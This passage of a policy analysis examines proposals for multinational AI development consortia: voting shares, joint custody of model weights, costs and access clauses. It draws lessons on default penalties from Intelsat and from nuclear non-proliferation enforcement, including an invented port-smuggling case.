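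The other designs rely on the United States or on a worldwide ban. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that countries outside the United States and China form a partnership to pool their chips, researchers and data. Members would get cheap, guaranteed access to the resulting models, possibly in proportion to what they contributed.

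| | Hausenloy and colleagues | Ho and colleagues | Belfield | Forethought | Abecassis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Member states | Governments and aid programmes, with companies as partners | The United States, allies and companies | Shareholders | Members, in money or in kind |
| Votes | Not set | Not set | Washington decides after consulting | By shares, 52% of them American | Left to the founders |
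| Who holds the weights | The single facility | The Collaborative or its suppliers | An American site, or a licensed body in each country | Each founder holds an encrypted part | Left to the founders |
| What outsiders get | An invitation to join | Not set | Not set | Limited API access and a share of profits | Possible research partnerships |
| Leaving | No terms | No terms | Members may withdraw | No terms | No terms |
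| Enforcement duty | Police the cap and refuse chips to violators | Possibly, as a condition of joining | Possibly, through his chip agreement | Cut off AI trade with countries that break the rules | None |

The missing exit terms could cause trouble, because a member that leaves takes its trained staff and perhaps a copy of the weights with it. A treaty could require a departing member to give a year's notice, sell back its shares, and let inspectors confirm that it has deleted its copy, though they could never be certain that it had not hidden another.

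Forethought would also reserve 10% of the shares for all countries "in good standing", half divided equally and half by population. If the project paid shareholders $100 billion a year, Ethiopia would receive roughly $100 million. To stay in good standing, a country only has to avoid unauthorised training above the threshold and aggression against members. Ethiopia has no plans for such training, so the project would be paying it for something it would do anyway. The same money could pay for a lot of customs work if the treaty made that a condition of good standing.

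### Whether one government could still cut the others off

Under Forethought's plan, the American majority could settle ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as releasing weights or enforcing the rules, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. The draft treaty leaves out the founders' agreement, so the United States could make major decisions alone if it held two-thirds of the counted votes. Companies could buy shares but not vote. If they bought all of the 23% on general sale and those votes went uncounted, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%. The other members could never reach two-thirds without American votes, so they could not penalise the United States for a default.

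Joint custody of the weights would give the other founders some protection. The project would encrypt the weights and give each founder a share of the key, so that unlocking them would take at least six founders. Cryptographers call this secret sharing. Suppose the key is 7 and any two holders should be able to recover it. The organisers pick a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and give each holder a different point on it, such as (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Two holders can draw the line and read off the key. A holder with only one point learns nothing useful, because lines through that point can cross the axis anywhere. To require six holders, the organisers use a curve that takes six points to determine. Real systems apply the same idea to enormous numbers.

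The US government could not then unlock the stored weights alone, while six of the other eight founders could unlock them without it. But a data centre has to unlock a model to run it, and half of the project's computing power would be in the United States, where the government could try to extract the weights.

The plan also gives the leaders of every founding member access to kill switches that can shut down the data centres if the United States tries to seize them. If one leader could use the switches alone, an angry government could cut off everybody, which joint ownership was meant to prevent. Requiring three founders to act together would reduce that danger but would slow the response in an emergency.

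Law may be a bigger weakness than encryption. The June order bound Anthropic wherever its computers were. Forethought proposes hiring a developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI, and Belfield proposes putting the computers in the United States under American security staff. In either case, a similar order could stop the service. Members would need American law to exempt the consortium's models from such orders, and they would need an operator outside the United States that could take over.

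This protection would make the limits easier to enforce. In the earlier invented example, a 25% yearly chance of an arbitrary cut-off led a country to build a fallback, and the regime then had to detect and punish 98% of defaults. If joint ownership reduced that chance to 5%, the country would not build one, and the regime would need to detect and punish only 39%.

### Intelsat

Forethought takes its model from Intelsat, which the United States and a group of mostly Western countries founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. Comsat, a private company created by an act of Congress, represented the United States, managed the system and held 61% of the shares. Under the interim agreement, admitting new members could not reduce Comsat's share below 50.6%. But to decide important matters, Comsat also needed the support of other members holding at least 12.5% of the shares.

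A permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 tied each member's investment to its use of the satellites. If a country's share of the traffic rose from 5% to 8%, it had to buy another 3% of the system from members whose shares had fallen. It then paid 8% of new investment, received 8% of the returns and had 8% of the votes on the board. No member could cast more than 40% of those votes. As other countries made more calls, Comsat's share fell to about a quarter by the 1980s.

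An AI consortium could use the same rule. If it cost $20 billion a year to run and Japan used 10% of its computing time, Japan would pay $2 billion and have 10% of the votes. This avoids much of the arguing over national income or the number of chips, because a government that understates its needs gets less computing time. But a poor country would have little say until it could afford to use the models, and a fund might have to buy its first share.

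The United States had a reason to share satellites that may not apply to AI. An international phone call needs equipment at both ends, so Comsat needed foreign governments to build ground stations. An American AI developer can serve American customers without help from Germany. Forethought suggests allies could threaten to withhold chipmaking machines or supply China instead, and Belfield adds that they could put their chips, talent and electricity into a rival project. He doubts this threat is very credible, because the East Asian allies rely on the United States for defence.

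Intelsat's members still depended on the United States, even though they owned part of the consortium. In the early 1970s, France and West Germany needed an American rocket to launch their own communications satellite, Symphonie. Washington agreed on the condition that they use it only for experiments, because a commercial service might compete with Intelsat. The dispute strengthened the French case for a European rocket, which became Ariane. A consortium that trained its models on American chips could face similar conditions and would have a similar reason to look for another supplier.

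By the 1990s, private satellites and undersea cables were taking Intelsat's customers. Congress passed a law in 2000 that threatened to restrict Intelsat's American business unless it privatised, and its members turned it into a company in 2001. A small treaty organisation survived to make sure poorer countries kept their connections. Since the owners of an AI consortium might also sell it, its treaty should require any buyer to honour the members' right to access.

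### What governments started in 2026

The closest thing to a consortium so far is the European Future AI Initiative. France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg launched it in Paris on 2 December, with support from the European Commission. According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle*, the French presidency valued the first phase at more than €1 billion. Private partners, including the American chip designer AMD and the German company Schwarz Digits, would contribute €800 million of this over five years, partly as computing time and engineering help. The states plan a public consortium that would own a non-profit laboratory and be open to other countries. Work should begin in 2027, according to Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży*.

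The seven governments are also considering a contribution of 100 million hours of processor time a year, equivalent to about 11,400 processors running continuously. If these were Nvidia H100s working at 40% of their rated speed, they would perform about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations in a year, or about a seventh of the threshold at which Forethought would require approval for a single training run.

The laboratory will study models of the physical world, new training methods and tools for science, rather than trying to copy the leading chatbots. Its founders favour open science but have not decided how to license the models. If the laboratory publishes the weights, the consortium will have nothing to withhold from a member that defaults. The announced terms do not require members to help enforce limits on AI.

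A second European project has already committed to an open model. AI Central's *Sovereign Compute* (2026) reports that in June the Commission awarded a group led by the Italian company Domyn up to 2.5% of the EU's shared supercomputing capacity for a year. The group, called EUROPA, is to build a model with 400 billion weights that works in all 24 official EU languages. The model should help European companies and schools, but because it will be open, nobody could withhold it from a defaulter.

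Fear of losing access is clearly part of the motive for these projects. At the Paris meeting, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that the United States and China had both restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026).

### The cost of a competitive model

Abecassis and colleagues projected past trends forward to estimate what the leading developers would spend.

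| Year | Largest training run ($ billion) | Largest computing cluster ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| 2026 | 1.1 | 5.7 |
| 2027 | 2.8 | 10.8 |
| 2028 | 6.6 | 20.6 |

A consortium that built a leading cluster each year from 2026 to 2028 would spend about $37 billion, more than thirty times what the European initiative has announced for its first phase. Twenty rich countries could afford this at less than $2 billion each. But these estimates are very uncertain, and some others are far higher. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if the growth in computing power continues.

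Money might not be enough for the partnership to catch up with the United States. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the United States had computing power equivalent to 1,079,000 H100 chips in October 2025, compared with 79,000 for the rest of the G7 combined. The EU plans five large data centres with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027, but this may not narrow the gap because the United States is building more too. Abecassis and colleagues also argue that the partnership could recruit well, because 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes people who moved to California years ago, many of whom may not want to return.

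Their best argument is that clever methods can make up for a smaller budget, as DeepSeek and Mistral have shown. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* likewise recommended that an EU-led group bet on new approaches such as AI for robots. Leicht (2026) is more pessimistic in *The Moonshot*. He accepts that a country would need its own frontier system if such systems were decisive and the United States were unreliable, but he says middle powers have tried for years without getting close.

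Free models are only about three to eight months behind the frontier, so members of a consortium that finished six months behind it would have paid billions for a guaranteed right to something that a defaulter could download. Abecassis and colleagues reply that governments may soon, for security reasons, stop companies from publishing their best models. That would make a consortium's own model much more valuable, but Chinese and European developers were still publishing strong models in November 2026.

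A consortium that included the United States would probably have a frontier model, but its other members would remain exposed to American decisions. If they left the United States out, they would have more control over their model, but it might not be good enough for withholding access to matter.

### Whether a joint project would speed up the race

Another developer could make the race more dangerous. If a European or allied project came close to the leading companies, those companies might cut safety testing to stay ahead, and the project's funders might press it to do the same.

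*Taking control* (2023) answers that a worldwide cap on computing power would let a single project do its research without being drawn into a race. This is convincing if the cap works, but then it would mainly be the cap, not the consortium, that prevented the race, and a consortium founded earlier would have to compete until the cap took effect. Belfield proposes reducing the number of competitors by having the newest chips sold first, and perhaps eventually only, to the joint project. Private developers would then have a reason to join, which might leave one Western project instead of four. China would still be outside, though, and might try harder to catch up.

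Forethought accepts that its project would speed up AI development somewhat. The project would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, so that it could gain a lead and then slow down at dangerous moments. The author would "gladly trade" an earlier arrival of AGI for more control over its development. The trade looks bad if the project speeds up development without gaining a lead, for example because a rival steals its methods.

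A partnership without the United States or China is the hardest to defend. Abecassis and colleagues say it need not lead the field and could compete on reliability instead of scale. Ho and colleagues suggest that a neutral coalition with good technology might calm a race, because a state that fell behind would have less to fear. Both effects are possible, but a partnership that joined no cap would still be one more group trying to build more powerful models.

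A consortium could avoid much of this problem by licensing an existing frontier model instead of building one, then holding the weights jointly and running them in several member countries. This would add no new frontier developer and should cost less than training a new model. It would also suit a restraint regime that stopped frontier training, since the licensed model would not fall behind. However, the developer's government would have to permit the transfer, and neither Washington nor Beijing has offered a leading closed model on such terms.

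### A model access clause

None of these designs ties a member's yearly access to a measured record of enforcement. The following clause would do so, using illustrative numbers.

1. Every member may use the consortium's current models, up to the computing time it has paid for or earned through work. No government may suspend this right by its own order.
2. Each January, outside auditors publish a list of the enforcement tasks that each member owed in the past year and how many it completed on time. They count only tasks that the consortium assigned in advance and that the member was able to perform.
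3. A member that completed at least 90% keeps its full access for the coming year.
4. A member below 90% has 30 days to correct errors in the record or finish the work. If it does neither, its computing time falls by half until the auditors confirm that it has caught up. Only the body that rules on defaults may impose a heavier penalty.
5. Hospitals, registered cyber defenders and safety testers keep their normal use throughout.
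6. A member with reduced access still pays its share of the costs. The consortium divides the unused time among members in good standing.
7. A member that blocks another member's rightful access, or orders a company to do so, is itself in default. The consortium's sites in other countries then take over the service.

The first reduction happens without a vote, so a powerful member cannot protect its allies by refusing to act. Similarly, an Intelsat member automatically lost its rights if its payments were more than three months late.

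Under the sixth rule, a defaulting member keeps paying and the others get more computing time, whereas a commercial supplier loses a customer's fees when it cuts the customer off. The other members would be more willing to apply the penalty, but they might also welcome an undeserved one, so the auditors should not work for any member.

The last rule works only if the other sites have enough chips and can unlock the weights. Under Forethought's plan, half the computing power would be outside the United States, and six of the other eight founders could unlock a stored copy. If Washington ordered the American sites to stop serving foreigners, the remaining members could continue with that half until they built more.

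## Deciding that a member has defaulted and applying the penalty

Auditors can count the tasks a member left unfinished, but somebody still has to decide whether the member had an excuse, how heavy to make the penalty and when to end it. Governments have had to make similar decisions about nuclear technology, which suppliers sell only to countries that accept certain conditions.

### From the first report to restored access

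A regime should settle the procedure before anyone defaults, because afterwards each member will know whom a rule would help.

1. An event named in the treaty opens a case, such as a payment that is 90 days late.
2. Inspectors who work for neither the accuser nor the accused collect the evidence.
3. The member receives their findings and a deadline for correcting the failure.
4. A panel decides whether the member failed in its duty and whether it had a good excuse.
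5. The member loses the access that the treaty specifies, starting with lower limits.
6. Judges who took no part in the decision hear any appeal. The penalty stays in force meanwhile, because otherwise a defaulter would appeal just to gain time.
7. Access returns when the member passes a test set out in the decision.

Lifting the penalty should not need a vote. If it did, members with a grudge could keep it in place after the state had improved, which would give the state less reason to improve.

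### Automatic triggers and votes

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, has both an automatic penalty and one that requires a vote. Under the IAEA's statute, a member automatically loses its vote when its unpaid dues reach two years' worth, as under Article 19 of the UN Charter. A member that persistently violates the statute can be suspended only if the Board of Governors recommends it and two-thirds of the members voting agree. Deciding whether a violation is persistent takes judgement, unlike adding up unpaid dues.

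A defaulter's friends cannot block an automatic penalty. But a penalty triggered by a fixed number of failures may not distinguish neglect from bad luck. Suppose smugglers send ten consignments of chips a year through a port. A careful port that catches 90% of them has a 7% chance of missing three or more, while a careless one that catches 60% has an 83% chance. Three misses would then be a fairly good sign of carelessness. But if smugglers send 30 consignments, even the careful port has a 59% chance of missing at least three. Three known misses should therefore open a case automatically, and a panel should decide whether the port did its job.

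| Duty | What opens a case | How the penalty follows |
|---|---|---|
| Pay dues | A payment 90 days late | Automatically |
| Complete the container checks ordered | Fewer than 90% done in a year | Automatically, after 30 days to catch up |
| Answer reports of smuggled chips | No written findings after 60 days | A warning, then automatically |
| Stop restricted chips at the port | Three leaks in 12 months | After a panel's finding |
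| Share intelligence about hidden data centres | Evidence that a member withheld what it knew | After a panel's finding and a vote |

A regime can also let a panel's decision take effect unless the members vote to stop it. At the World Trade Organization, a panel's ruling stands unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. But the United States blocked the appointment of new appeals judges, and by December 2019 too few were left to hear a case. A losing government could then avoid a ruling by appealing it. An AI treaty should keep judges in office until their replacements arrive.

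### What nuclear buyers had to accept

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 combines a duty with a benefit. Article III, as published in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, requires members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards (inspections and accounting checks) on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. Article IV recognises every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy and promises the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge.

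Article III also bars members from supplying nuclear material or equipment to a country without nuclear weapons unless safeguards cover the material involved. Suppliers generally took this to mean only the material connected with the sale. A country outside the treaty could therefore buy an inspected reactor while running another that nobody inspected.

Supplier countries closed this gap in Warsaw in April 1992. They agreed to sell only to countries that had put all their present and future peaceful nuclear activities under safeguards (IAEA, *Statement on Full-Scope Safeguards*, 1992). The policy exempted existing contracts and items essential to the safety of existing plants. The 27 countries, which coordinate their export rules through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, also recognised that commercial competition could undermine their shared aims (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 1992).

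Most of these conditions concern a buyer's own nuclear activities, but some concern enforcement against others. Under the group's 2011 guidelines, in IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Netherlands* (2011), suppliers should consider withholding a sale if a buyer's weak controls on exports and goods in transit might let nuclear items reach someone else. To buy a plant for enriching uranium, a state must have reported to the UN Security Council that it has effective export controls. An AI regime would ask for something similar from a state with a busy port.

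The guidelines are less firm about penalties. If the IAEA's Board finds that a buyer has broken its safeguards obligations, the suppliers must meet within a month, but they have no deadline for agreeing on a response. Each government decides for itself whether to stop selling, unless the Security Council decides for all of them.

The Agency has powers of its own over the aid it arranges. Its inspectors report a breach to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. The Board calls on the state to correct the breach and informs the other members and the UN. If the state doesn't correct it within a "reasonable time", the Board may reduce or suspend aid and ask for equipment back. The statute doesn't define "reasonable time", so a Board that wants to avoid a confrontation can keep waiting.

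### The 2007 cut in aid to Iran

The Board found in September 2005 that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement. In December 2006, the Security Council ordered sanctions and limited the Agency's technical cooperation with Iran mainly to food, farming, medicine, safety and other humanitarian purposes. The Agency's staff then reviewed all 55 projects open to Iran. IAEA's *Cooperation between the Islamic Republic of Iran and the Agency* (2007) gives the results below.

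| Result | National | Regional | Interregional | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 11 | 20 | 2 | 33 |
| Allow only activities approved case by case | 1 | 10 | 1 | 12 |
| Stop | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 |

Iran kept the Agency's help with cancer treatment, foot-and-mouth disease and reactor safety. It lost help with planning future nuclear power stations, setting up a nuclear technology centre and using radiation to make cables.

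The Board approved the cuts by consensus in March 2007, although some developing countries disliked the precedent. Boureston and Lacey report in *Nuclear Technical Cooperation* that Cuba, Indonesia and others complained that the Board was using aid as a political tool. According to Gulf News' *22 projects to be suspended*, even countries that usually supported Iran agreed, because the Agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, had recommended the cuts on the Security Council's authority.

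The Board therefore imposed the penalty, but almost 18 months after it found the breach. The cuts also cost the other members very little, since no exporter lost a large contract. The Associated Press's *UN nuclear agency suspends some technical aid projects with Tehran* called the punishment "symbolically significant" and noted that only North Korea and Saddam Hussein's Iraq had faced it before.

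Iran insisted that losing the aid would not affect its enrichment work, according to DW's *IAEA Cuts Aid to Iran* (2007). Iran had a reason to play down the loss, but the claim is plausible because help with making cables was worth much less to it than enriching uranium. The cuts may have been meant mainly to keep the Agency from helping a weapons programme. If so, Iran's refusal to stop enriching does not show that they failed. For an AI regime meant to change a government's behaviour, the case is a warning that members may agree most easily on penalties too small to matter.

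### The 2008 waiver for India

India never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it tested nuclear weapons in 1974 and 1998. Under the 1992 rule, it could buy almost nothing from the suppliers while it kept part of its nuclear programme closed to inspectors. In September 2008, at the urging of the United States, the 45 members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed to sell to it anyway.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers’ Group (NSG)* (2008) let suppliers sell to Indian civilian plants that were under safeguards, while India's military plants stayed outside them. The group cited India's commitments to separate its civilian plants from its military ones, continue its moratorium on nuclear tests, maintain effective export controls, and refrain from supplying enrichment technology to countries that lacked it. These last two commitments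 limit what others can do.

Supporters argued that partial inspection was better than what existed before. ElBaradei, quoted by the IAEA, called the inspection agreement behind the waiver "good for India" and good for non-proliferation. The Agency aimed to have 14 Indian reactors under safeguards by 2014, up from six, according to Scoop's *IAEA Approves India Nuclear Safeguards Agreement* (2008). In *Statement by Minister of External Affairs Mr. Pranab Mukherjee* (2008), India's foreign minister welcomed the waiver as a way to meet the country's energy and development needs.

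More than 150 experts and organisations from 24 countries had urged the suppliers to refuse India the waiver, according to the Arms Control Association's *Experts and Organizations from 24 Countries Call on Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2008). Kimball (2008), the association's director, argued that India's political promises were weaker than the legal duties of treaty members. He also warned that imported fuel would free India's own scarce uranium for bombs and lead Pakistan to respond. The waiver was unfair to countries that had given up nuclear weapons to qualify for the same trade.

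Critics also objected that the group had not agreed what would happen if India broke its promises. Squassoni (2008), in *Missed Opportunity*, pointed out that the suppliers could not agree publicly to end sales automatically after another nuclear test, and she expected India to exploit their differences. Kimball thought a test would end most trade in practice, because Japan and several other suppliers had said it should. But American law already required the United States to stop its trade after a test, and without a common rule, a less strict supplier could have taken over those sales.

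India had not defaulted, because it had never accepted the duty that the suppliers waived. But the case shows how suppliers can drop a condition when the powerful ones among them want to make a sale. The group decided by consensus, so any of its 45 members could have blocked the waiver. Members proposed more than 50 amendments in August, but according to Squassoni the final text contained only a dozen superficial changes. She doubted that smaller countries could have held out for long, because the United States, France and Russia all expected to benefit.

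The suppliers kept some of their leverage. Withholding trade for years had helped them get promises from India. The waiver relaxed their conditions for selling India ordinary reactors, but it left in place their restrictions on enrichment technology, which is the most dangerous kind. In 2011 they tightened those restrictions by requiring buyers to belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which excluded India.

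### A port that lets chips through three times

In this invented case, a port state has agreed to check 30,000 containers a year for restricted AI chips. In return, it can use the regime's models and buy advanced chips.

| Date | What happens | What the rules require |
|---|---|---|
| 10 February 2030 | Auditors abroad find 40 chips missing and trace them to a container that left through the port | The port state has 60 days to explain |
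| 1 April | It reports that a false label fooled its officers | No penalty |
| 3 June | Auditors trace another 64 missing chips to the port | Another 60 days |
| 30 August | The port state answers 28 days late | An automatic warning |
| 14 October | Auditors trace 120 more | Three leaks in 12 months open a case |
| 25 November | Inspectors deliver their findings | 60 days to correct the failure |
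| 24 January 2031 | The port fails a second test | The case goes to the panel |
| 10 February | The panel finds a default by four votes to one | The penalty starts in 14 days unless two-thirds of members vote to stop it |
| 24 February | Partial suspension begins | The port state may appeal |
| 15 April | The appeal judges uphold the default | The penalty continues |
| 16 June | The port has passed two tests in a row | Access to models returns automatically |

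The port completed 28,000 of its 30,000 checks, or 93%, which is enough to avoid an automatic penalty. But when inspectors examine photographs of 500 checks, 150 show unopened boxes. The inspectors also hide 50 test packages in containers. The officers find 30, but the treaty requires them to find at least 40. A port that finds 90% of packages on average has only about a 1% chance of failing this test, so bad luck is unlikely to explain the result.

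From October, members send their chips by other routes while the inspectors work. The rerouting is a precaution, like the suspension that nuclear suppliers may consider during an inquiry. The port state keeps its access to AI in the meantime. The port's officers find 33 packages in the January test. Under the partial suspension, the state gets new models six months late, can use existing ones half as much and can't buy advanced chips. Its hospitals, cyber defenders and safety testers keep their normal access.

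On appeal, the port state argues that the second container arrived from another member already sealed and that its officers had no right to open it. The judges agree and remove that leak from the state's record. They still uphold the default, because the panel based it on the failed tests, not the number of leaks. The state then buys better scanners, and its officers find 46 packages in April and 45 in June. It may buy chips again in December if it passes another test. A second default within two years would lead straight to full suspension.

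The penalty would not deter every port state. In the earlier customs example, better scanners cost $3 million a year. If the lower limits take away 40% of the value of access, as in the graduated penalties example, 16 weeks of them cost a state more than the scanners only if its access is worth over about $24 million a year. A poor state that makes little use of AI might lose less by going without the scanners, unless the ban on buying chips also hurts it.

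The procedure is also slow compared with the danger. The three consignments contained 224 chips. If they were all as powerful as Nvidia H100s and reached the same buyer, the buyer would need about seven weeks to complete the amount of training that Scher and colleagues would prohibit. The penalty began 19 weeks after the third leak. It could make the port more careful in future, but to prevent the training, investigators would have to find the missing chips long before the panel met.

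### How the procedure could fail

Members might excuse a state they depend on. If half the members used data centres in the port state, they might vote to cancel its penalty. The treaty could require the panel to publish its finding anyway, and let any waiver lapse after six months unless two-thirds of the members renewed it. This would make the favour visible and force members to defend it repeatedly. But it might not stop a determined great power from securing a waiver, since the United States persuaded the other 44 nuclear suppliers to accept the waiver for India.

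An accusation might also rest on secret evidence. For example, an intelligence service might report that port officials took bribes but refuse to explain how it knows. The port state cannot answer the claim without seeing the evidence, and the service may be wrong, as American and British agencies were about Iraq's weapons in 2003. A secret tip should therefore be enough to start an inspection but not to prove a default. The inspectors would have to find evidence they could show to both sides, such as bank records or a test package that an official let through. Some guilty states would escape the penalty under this rule, particularly if they had time to destroy their records.

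A supplier could cut off the port state over alleged smuggling when its real aim was to help its own data-centre companies or win a trade dispute. The nuclear guidelines leave room for this because suppliers reserve the right to add their own conditions. An AI treaty could forbid a supplier to cut off a member for neglecting enforcement unless the panel had found a default. It could also require each supplier to deposit money that the regime could use to buy replacement services for a member that was wrongly cut off. However, a supplier could cite national security instead, as Washington did in June 2026. A rich government might also be willing to lose its deposit, and no court could make it restore access to the models.

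Finally, the punished state might turn to a rival supplier. If an American supplier halved the state's access, a Chinese company could offer to replace what it had lost, perhaps in return for leaving the regime. Members could promise not to replace the lost access themselves, and the state would be less likely to leave if it knew exactly which tests would end the penalty. But the promise would not bind suppliers outside the regime, and nobody could withdraw model weights that the state had already downloaded.

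A state can also leave to escape a penalty. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. An AI treaty could require a year's notice, allow open cases to continue, and require a departing state to return chips it had bought as a member. The return of chips would be hard to enforce. Boureston and Lacey thought a nuclear supplier was unlikely to be able to recover material it had already delivered, and a government that had just left the regime would have little reason to send back its chips.
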